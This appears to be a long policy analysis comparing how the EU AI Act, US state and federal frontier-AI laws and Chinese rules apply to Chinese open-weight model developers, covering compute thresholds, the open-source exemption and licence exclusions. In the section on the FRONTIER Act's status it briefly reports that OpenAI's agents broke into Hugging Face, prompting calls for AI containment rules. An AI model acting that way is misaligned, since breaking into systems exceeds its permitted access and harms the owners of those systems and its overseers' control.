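| Appoint an authorised representative, if outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | No | No | Yes |

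Every provider still has two duties, one of which is to publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for this summary is mandatory, and according to the law firm Skadden, a provider must publish everything in it. The provider must state which public and private datasets it used, whether it used data from its own users or from websites, and how it removed illegal content and respected copyright.

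A copyright policy must set out how the developer will comply with EU law, including how it will respect publishers who have reserved their rights. Yew and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the Union, so this requirement may demand less of developers outside Europe. If the law does not cover such training, a Chinese laboratory may have to write a policy for rules that did not apply when it trained its model.

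Slaughter and May warn that acting as a representative brings governance work and liability. A representative also gives the authorities someone they can reach when the provider is on another continent.

### Crossing 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so how a developer counts those operations can decide whether the presumption applies. The European Commission expects developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the computation behind any existing weights they built on. They need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a stronger model from which they distilled their own.

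A developer must count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including any answers it discards. If a laboratory collects a million answers from an American model and trains on the best 100,000, it must count the computation behind all million, though that is usually tiny compared with the computation used to train the American model. It need not count the computation behind publicly accessible answers.

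The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a laboratory that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 10.4 × 10^24, just over the 10^25 threshold. Outsiders have a harder time because they must guess from the model's size and hardware.

Later training by the same developer usually adds to the total. The Commission treats a model's life as starting at the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and counts everything the developer does afterwards as part of the same model. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by further training the base of GLM-5.2, so on this reading the two share one total. Clifford Chance notes that earlier working documents would have treated large enough changes by the original developer as a new model, but the final version seems to omit this rule.

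A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts. A foreign laboratory might argue that it need not notify yet because it has not decided to release the model in Europe. In its transitional guidance, the Commission asks for early notice from providers training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market", which leaves some room for that argument.

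A provider can rebut the presumption by proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Strong safeguards do not rebut it, because the Commission considers that they reduce a model's systemic risk without removing it. The most advanced models change over time, so a model that counted as one of them in 2025 may not in 2027. Open-weight developers could cite their models' lag of several months behind the frontier as evidence. If the Commission accepted the argument, the model would lose its systemic-risk status and could qualify for the open-source exemption again.

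If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk, even though it performs about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The Commission can still designate a model like this individually if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had prompted discussion of this problem within the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation, and he said the threshold should change over time. In September 2026 Slaughter and May were still urging the Commission to explore its options "with some urgency".

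### Models already on the market

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Its provider does not have to retrain the model or remove data where that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but it must disclose and justify the gaps.

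The European Commission applies this extra time to a model's entire life. Because later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, a developer could claim that an update it released in 2026 also has until August 2027. The guidelines don't clearly prevent this. The advantage is temporary and shrinks as developers start new pre-training runs.

### Qualifying for the open-source exemption

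The exemption has conditions on the licence, payment and what the developer publishes. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, so the exemption covers many models that are open-weight but not open-source in the stricter sense.

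The European Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, such as limiting the model to research or non-commercial use, prohibiting redistribution, requiring an extra licence once a product passes a set number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. The licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the prohibition is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. The developer may verify users for security, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin.

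The Commission counts more than a download fee as payment for a model. A developer loses the exemption if the model is available only on the developer's own website and that site charges for access or shows paid advertising. It also loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, or must hand over personal data for anything other than security. A developer can sell optional services, such as a premium version with more features, and keep the exemption as long as anyone can still use the basic model freely. Zhipu could therefore publish a model's weights and sell its own hosted service without losing the exemption, because customers could run the weights elsewhere.

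The House committees describe newer Chinese licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. These licences almost certainly disqualify a model from the exemption, because they combine a restriction based on scale with a requirement for a separate commercial licence, and the Commission rejects both. If the negotiation leads to a fee, that also counts as monetisation, which the Commission says includes charging for use "over a certain scale". The developer loses the exemption for the whole model even if the clause applies only to the largest companies and most users pay nothing.

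Tencent's 2024 community licence for its Hunyuan models, for example, requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Tencent may refuse. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 is a harder case. It requires products above a certain number of users or amount of revenue to display the model's name prominently. Displaying a name resembles the credit that the Commission allows, but the requirement applies only above a certain scale, so Moonshot could not be sure of the exemption.

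A lab that loses the exemption must prepare the two sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. Chinese companies that try to earn more from their open models therefore take on more duties in Europe and become easier for the authorities to contact. This applies only below the systemic-risk threshold, because developers of models above it have these duties under any licence.

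### Excluding the EU in the licence

A developer can try to avoid these duties by keeping its model out of Europe. According to the European Commission, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market once the product is, and the original developer is the model's provider. The Commission makes an exception if the developer has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products intended for the EU. The company that built the product then becomes the model's provider.

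Tencent's Hunyuan licence comes close to what the Commission describes. It covers everywhere except a few places, including the EU, and prohibits using or distributing the model or its output there. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 exclude less. They withhold the licence from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there, but let Europeans use products that contain the model. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into a product and sell it in Germany with Meta's permission. Meta probably remains the model's provider in that case, because it has not excluded that use.

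The guidelines leave open whether a licence clause is enough to exclude the EU when anyone in Germany can still download the weights. The Commission could argue that it is not enough if the developer leaves the weights on a public site and blocks nobody. Slaughter and May note that separate guidance on high-risk AI systems under the Act casts doubt on relying only on terms of use. The developer could answer that the Commission asked for a clear exclusion and did not mention technical barriers. A careful developer would also block European downloads, though copies on other sites would limit the effect.

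A regional exclusion also rules out the open-source exemption, because people in the EU cannot freely use the model. A small-model developer who wants to avoid paperwork is usually better off publishing under a fully open licence and accepting the two remaining duties. Exclusion makes more sense for a developer whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

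Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, and the Commission does not want to treat all of them as providers. It treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the company's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

For a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. Not knowing the figure can make the test much stricter. If the original model took 2 × 10^24 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 6.7 × 10^23, about twenty times the limit for one that doesn't. The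 open-source exemption makes modifiers more likely to lack the figure, because it frees the original developer from giving documentation to companies that build on the model.

Skadden expects that fine-tuning will rarely reach these limits, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as high enough to leave out most adaptations. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

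A company that modifies a model can also push it over the systemic-risk threshold. For example, if a company uses 3 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that took 8 × 10^24 to train, it becomes the provider because it has used more than a third of the original amount. The computation behind the existing weights seems to count towards the total, so the modified model would reach 1.1 × 10^25 operations and fall under the presumption, although neither company crossed the threshold alone.

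Removing a model's safeguards may be the modification that matters most for safety, but the amount of computation used is a poor guide to its importance. The House committees expect it to cost only a few thousand dollars. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or about 9 × 10^21 operations on chips that sustain 10^15 a second. That is less than a thousandth of the limit for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The one-third limit is only indicative, and the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. Otherwise the original developer remains the only provider, and must consider before release that people will remove the safeguards.

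### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

A provider can show compliance with the Act by following an approved code of practice. The Commission approved one for general-purpose models on 1 August 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to the copyright chapter agree to follow websites' instructions for web crawlers, avoid piracy sites, respect paywalls and name a contact for complaints.

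Signing the code is voluntary. When monitoring signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the code, and it may take their commitments into account if it fines them. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information. Slaughter and May are less sure of the benefits of signing, since the code goes beyond the Act in places and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They think non-signatories with good arguments may still comply, but those without them run a clearly higher risk.

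Most prominent providers had signed the code of practice by August 2025, according to Skadden. The Commission's list then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance with its other duties in another way. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No major Chinese laboratory was on that first list. The Act's duties still apply to these laboratories, but the Commission knows less about how they comply because they had not signed. If a Chinese laboratory's model qualifies for the open-source exemption, only the copyright chapter bears on its remaining duties.

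### Three worked cases

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen trains a language model with 2 × 10^24 operations, uploads it to a public repository and lets anyone use it for any purpose as long as they credit the company. The start-up also sells a hosted version. The model generates text and took more than 10^23 operations to train, so it is general-purpose. The upload places the model on the EU market, with the start-up as its provider, and the sale of a hosted version suggests that the upload is part of a commercial activity.

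Because the licence is open, the weights are free and the hosted version is optional, the start-up qualifies for the exemption if it publishes the required information about the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, but it does not need technical documentation for the authorities or a representative in Europe. If it later changes the licence to make companies with more than a million users pay, it will need the documentation and the representative as well.

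Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou uploads a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations under the same permissive licence. The upload again places the model on the market, but the Act presumes systemic risk, so the exemption no longer applies. The laboratory must notify the Commission, appoint a representative before the upload, prepare the documentation and carry out the Article 55 duties. It can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the best ones. But the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and at four times the threshold, this model's benchmark results would have to be weak to persuade it.

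Some of the systemic-risk duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. A provider must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but the laboratory cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. It must also protect the model against theft, which does little once it has published the weights. It can therefore do its most useful work before publication, when it can still test for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release the model. The law gives the laboratory no cost advantage over OpenAI in Europe, though the laboratory may not comply.

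Suppose the laboratory's licence excludes the EU, including products meant for the EU, but a German company still uses the model in a maintenance assistant for factory machines. If the exclusion is effective, the German company becomes the provider of both the model and its own product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that duties can apply at both levels, and here the German company would bear both.

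The company would face systemic-risk duties for a model it did not train. It would have to evaluate the model, summarise training data it has never seen and describe a training process it knows only from the laboratory's publications. The Commission lets a company that modifies a model document only its own changes, but this company became the provider through the exclusion, and the guidelines do not clearly apply that limit to it. It would also breach the laboratory's licence. Using the assistant only in its own factories might not avoid these duties, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. Its lawyers would probably advise it to choose another model.

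The exclusion therefore helps the laboratory legally but loses it most of the European customers who follow the rules. The laboratory keeps its cost advantage in other markets, where the Act does not apply. If the exclusion fails because people in Germany could freely download the weights, the laboratory is the provider, as in the second case, and has probably breached several duties without noticing.

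### Whether the exemption is too wide or too narrow

Yew and colleagues argue that companies can exploit the exemption through open-washing, claiming the benefits of openness while giving the public little of value. A developer might use a restrictive licence, or publish a model that only the richest companies can afford to run. Yew and colleagues wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and objected that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission has since ruled out many restrictive licences, but a developer can still qualify without publishing its training data or the safety filters it uses in its own product. A model that is very expensive to run can also qualify.

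Their objection that the exemption works as a subsidy for large companies seems weaker. They suggest that a company might publish a free model to hurt competitors, and that the exemption would reward it. But the exemption saves only paperwork and the cost of a representative, which is unlikely to persuade a large company to give away a model that cost millions to train.

A more serious complaint is that capable models can fall below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Kimi K2.5 may be one, and any developer that distils a strong model into one trained with less compute could produce another. If such a model has a fully open licence, it avoids the systemic-risk duties and its provider does not need a representative in Europe. The Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk, but anyone may have copied the weights by the time it finishes its assessment.

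Critics can argue that the exemption is too narrow, since a small team that gives its work away must still write a copyright policy and document its training data, and loses even this limited relief if it charges very large companies. The European Commission defends the two remaining duties on the grounds that published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. A company that earns money from large users can also better afford the documentation, and the Commission does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation.

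Open developers lose their exemption above 10^25 operations and then have the same duties as closed ones. These duties are harder for them to meet because they lack the means to monitor users or fix problems, so some may stop publishing their best models in Europe. The Commission responds that openness alone cannot excuse a provider once a model poses systemic risk. That is reasonable, since the developer cannot withdraw weights if testing was inadequate.

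Letting open-weight developers skip appointing a representative is the hardest part of the exemption to defend. Publishing weights and architecture makes some documentation redundant, but it does not give the authorities anyone to contact. A representative might be expensive for a start-up with ten employees, but the cost would be minor for Moonshot or Alibaba. Without one, the Commission must pursue compliance with the two remaining duties by writing to a company in China.

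## Checking whether US frontier laws cover the same developers

A small Chinese laboratory that uploads a general-purpose model has at least two duties in Europe but will usually have none under American frontier laws. Those laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and their heavier duties apply only to companies that also have large revenues or AI budgets. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Congress has been considering another, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would replace most of the states' requirements.

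### The size tests

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

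According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, on chips that sustain 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million, so a model just over the computation threshold could have escaped the original law. The amended law drops the cost test for models and, as Morrison Foerster explains, uses revenue to decide which developers are large.

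Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is modelled in significant part on the other two laws but makes one major addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states.

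The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text its sponsors released the day before introducing it, keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

| Law | Computation | Test for heavier duties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue test, aligned with California's | January 2027 |
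| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Not enacted |

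The federal bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the department. Very large developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate.

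An earlier draft of the bill, from June, set its main test at $500 million of annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The new test can cover a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little, so it fits several Chinese developers better than the old one did. But a company has to meet both parts of the test, so a laboratory with no product would stay out of the large tier whatever it spent.

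Registration would help with foreign companies in particular. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, the bill would create the first federal registry of frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. A privately held laboratory would have to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which could show whether a state fund is among its owners.

### Counting affiliates

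A rich parent company could easily avoid these size tests if it could put its AI work in a small subsidiary. California therefore adds up the revenue of every company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a parent with it, whether the control is direct or indirect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition.

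The federal text is narrower. It describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled that way. A parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly does not fit those words. This looks like a drafting slip, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office simply says that the bill measures revenue and spending together with those of affiliates. If nobody corrects it, a conglomerate's lawyers could argue that the parent's revenue does not count.

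### The link to the United States

SB 53's definitions contain no territorial test. A company in Hangzhou that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations meets the definition of a frontier developer, just as a company in San Francisco would, but California could not realistically claim authority over a model that nobody in the state can use.

New York's law is more explicit. The amended RAISE Act applies to developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its registration provision, published on Public.Law as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in the state. A foreign company that sells access to New Yorkers, or posts weights where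 they can download them, seems to meet this test.

The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese laboratory that sells model access to a business in Texas is engaged in foreign commerce, but one that serves only customers in China is not. A laboratory that publishes free weights for Americans to download is probably covered too, because the bill's definition of deploying a model does not mention payment.

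The phrase does less to extend the bill to conduct abroad. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly provides otherwise, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. The duty to publish a report when releasing a model to Americans should still apply, since the release happens partly in the United States. But the registration duty also covers developing a frontier model, and a laboratory that trains its models in Hangzhou could argue that this part does not apply to it. The bill has no sentence about foreign developers, and Congress could settle the point by adding one.

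The commerce wording also limits the spending test, though not the revenue test. The bill counts only AI spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". That covers practically all of an American laboratory's AI spending, but a Chinese laboratory that pays Chinese engineers and rents chips from a Chinese data centre could argue that little of its budget relates to American commerce. Two companies with identical budgets could then fall into different tiers, with lighter duties for the foreign one.

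### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in hardware and algorithms.

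Those advances call for opposite changes to the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^26 operations, including some whose models are by then unremarkable, and a higher threshold would exclude those companies. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations, and only a lower threshold would cover that developer. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer that reached it with that much computation would be far below the federal threshold, and the Under Secretary could not cover it without a new act of Congress.

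A power that can only narrow coverage reassures small developers, who fear that a regulator will gradually extend rules meant for the largest companies to them. It also leaves the decision to regulate more companies with elected legislators. But Congress would have to act each time efficiency gains let capable models fall below the law's threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model that falls below the EU threshold.

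The threshold may already miss strong models. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10^26 operations and training GPT-5 took about two-thirds. If the speculative GPT-5 figure is right, GPT-5 is not a frontier model under SB 53. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it has trained any other model above the threshold, but the law's model-by-model duties would apply only to models above it.

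Distillation makes it even easier to stay below the computing thresholds. The Californian and federal definitions count the developer's own training run and its later modifications, but not the computation used to train a stronger model whose answers the developer trained on.

### Two Chinese developers

An official applying these tests should begin with computation, because a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations falls outside all of them. Neither a model's parameter count nor its price shows whether it crossed that threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and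 trains on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. The official would then have to add the computation used for reinforcement learning, which the laws also count and which outsiders find hardest to estimate.

Chinese companies could reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips of the kind assumed above would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days, at a cost of $56 million, or about half of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Only a laboratory itself knows for certain whether it has crossed the threshold.

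The table assumes that both Zhipu, an independent laboratory, and Alibaba, a conglomerate, have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. CAISI put Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Alibaba's annual revenue is more than $100 billion, largely from online shopping.

| Test | Zhipu | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: over $500 million revenue last year | Fails; 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the test | Passes |
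| FRONTIER Act, large: over $50 million revenue in 36 months | Passes on 2025 alone | Passes |
| FRONTIER Act, large: at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Possible; needs an average of $333 million a year | Very likely passes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: over $5 billion revenue in 36 months | Almost certainly fails | Passes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Almost certainly fails | Depends on what counts as AI development |

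Zhipu would have to spend more than three times its 2025 revenue on AI every year to reach the federal large tier. That is conceivable for a company that investors valued at $65 billion. Because Zhipu is a listed company, an official could take a starting figure for research spending from its accounts, but would then have to decide how much of that spending was connected to American commerce. In California, Zhipu would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer until its revenue grew nearly fivefold.

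Alibaba's revenue would put it in the top category under any law that counts the whole group's revenue. Its spending is harder to classify. In February 2025 it announced at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of investment in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, but the federal bill counts only money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, so data centres that Alibaba rents to other companies would not qualify. If a fifth of the plan went to developing its own models, Alibaba would pass the $10 billion test, provided the commerce wording did not exclude money spent inside China.

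If neither company has trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, no American frontier law covers them, and none covers an American start-up that is also below it. In that case, it doesn't matter whether a law applies abroad. A Chinese laboratory below the threshold keeps its whole cost advantage over OpenAI in the American market without evading or breaking any of these laws.

### Open weights and the copies other people make

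None of the American definitions exempts models with published weights. Under SB 53, deploying a frontier model includes making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", which describes releasing weights better than offering a chatbot. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words. A developer above the threshold therefore has to publish its report when it posts the weights, as it would when launching a paid service.

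SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor "derivatives" of them posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies and copies that others had fine-tuned. An early version would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers or answer for what others trained those copies to do.

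The legislature changed the bill in response. It limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and shifted responsibility for a modified model to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it with a large amount of computation. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. SB 53, which became law a year later, has no category for derivative models.

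The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A change in how a developer deploys a model falls under this term if it is significant and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that sold access to a closed model and later published its weights would have to publish a new report with the results of its risk assessment by the day of release. It couldn't rely on tests of the closed version, where it could still monitor users and block requests.

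The bill imposes few duties after the release. A large developer's framework must cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights", so the duty to protect a model against theft ends when the developer publishes its weights. This makes more sense than the EU's rule, which applies the same security duty to weights that anyone can download. The developer would still have to report a disaster caused by a downloaded copy within 72 hours of learning about it, but it may never find out that one happened. The bill also does not explain what "loss of control" of a model, one of its reportable incidents, means when the developer has deliberately given up control.

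A business that hosts or adapts the weights is even less likely to have duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. An American cloud company can therefore sell access to a Chinese frontier model without taking on the developer's duties, even if the Chinese company ignores them.

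California's definition excludes most developers that modify an existing model, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second continues the training with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so on one reading the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computation to be its frontier developer. The federal wording is looser, and a regulator might argue that the second company trained a frontier model.

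The federal bill's emergency powers go further in covering copies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions and to any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, which seems intended to address distillation. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them. A Chinese laboratory that collected an American model's answers through fraudulent accounts is hardly acting together with the American company, so the order would cover the laboratory's model without binding the laboratory. The Secretary could issue a separate order against the laboratory only if its own model had used more than 10^26 operations.

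### What the bill would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have ended this restriction after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July text sets no end date.

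The restriction covers many more developers than the duties do. For this purpose, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. If a Chinese company matched the best American models with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have no federal duties, and states could not require a safety framework from it. Today a state could lower its own threshold to cover the company. Under the restriction, states could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they placed no obligations on how developers build, test or release models.

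### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December.

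The November elections made that timetable less important. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January. Any bill not enacted before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. The law firm thought the old Congress was more likely to take up restrictions on chip exports in its last weeks.

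On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised a Politico report that Trahan was already rewriting the bill. She might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

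That last change could matter more than the others for developers outside the federal thresholds. If a state law that covers smaller or more efficient developers counts as stricter, California could require a safety framework from a company at 5 × 10^25 operations even though the federal government did not. The drawback is that this would keep the patchwork of state rules that large developers want Congress to end, and a foreign laboratory might find 50 different thresholds easier to ignore than one.

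## What foreign developers must already do at home or by agreement

A Chinese laboratory outside the reach of American laws still has duties under Chinese law, so its advantage over an American rival is only the difference between the two sets of duties. In the earlier formulas, r is the cost that Chinese rules add to each of the laboratory's sales, and d is the delay they add to each release. Most Chinese AI rules apply only to services offered inside China, so r and d can be much smaller for a model sold abroad than for the same model sold at home.

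### Rules for services in China

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies that develop a model without offering it to that public are exempt. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' notes, China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have the same territorial limit. A service that a Shenzhen company sells only to Europeans therefore falls outside all three sets of rules.

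The 2023 measures are harder to apply to publishing weights. They cover open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note, but they regulate services and do not mention uploading weights. On a literal reading, a laboratory that only posts a model for download is not serving the Chinese public, while a company that uses those weights to run a chatbot in China is. The large laboratories also run chatbots in China, so they have to comply for those products, but the versions they publish for download need not go through the same checks.

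In China, an AI service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and AI regulator. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions, tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. None of the 31 risks concerns helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

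Since September 2025, providers have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it online, and may not remove the labels. The regulator seems to enforce these rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reported sanctions against several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying, though the report comes from a small news site.

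China's rules on services that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when someone threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The draft too applied only to services for the public in China.

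Some of this work affects foreign customers. If a developer removes politically sensitive material from the training data, or trains the model to refuse certain questions, the effects remain in the published weights wherever they are used. But a filter that the laboratory runs only on its Chinese chatbot adds nothing to the cost of a sale in Germany. The filing can delay a launch in China without delaying one abroad, so d may be zero for a foreign release.

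### Comparison with the EU's systemic-risk duties

The table sets the EU's main duties for a model with systemic risk against binding Chinese rules.

| EU duty | Closest binding Chinese rule | Is there a counterpart? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the Commission on crossing 10^25 operations | File a public service with the CAC, whatever computation the model used | Partly |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Explain the training data and algorithm to inspectors on request | Largely |
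| Adopt a copyright policy | Use lawful data sources and respect intellectual property | Largely |
| Publish a summary of the training data | None, though inspectors can ask for details | No |
| Evaluate the model for dangerous abilities | Test a public service for the 31 listed risks | No, for catastrophic risks |
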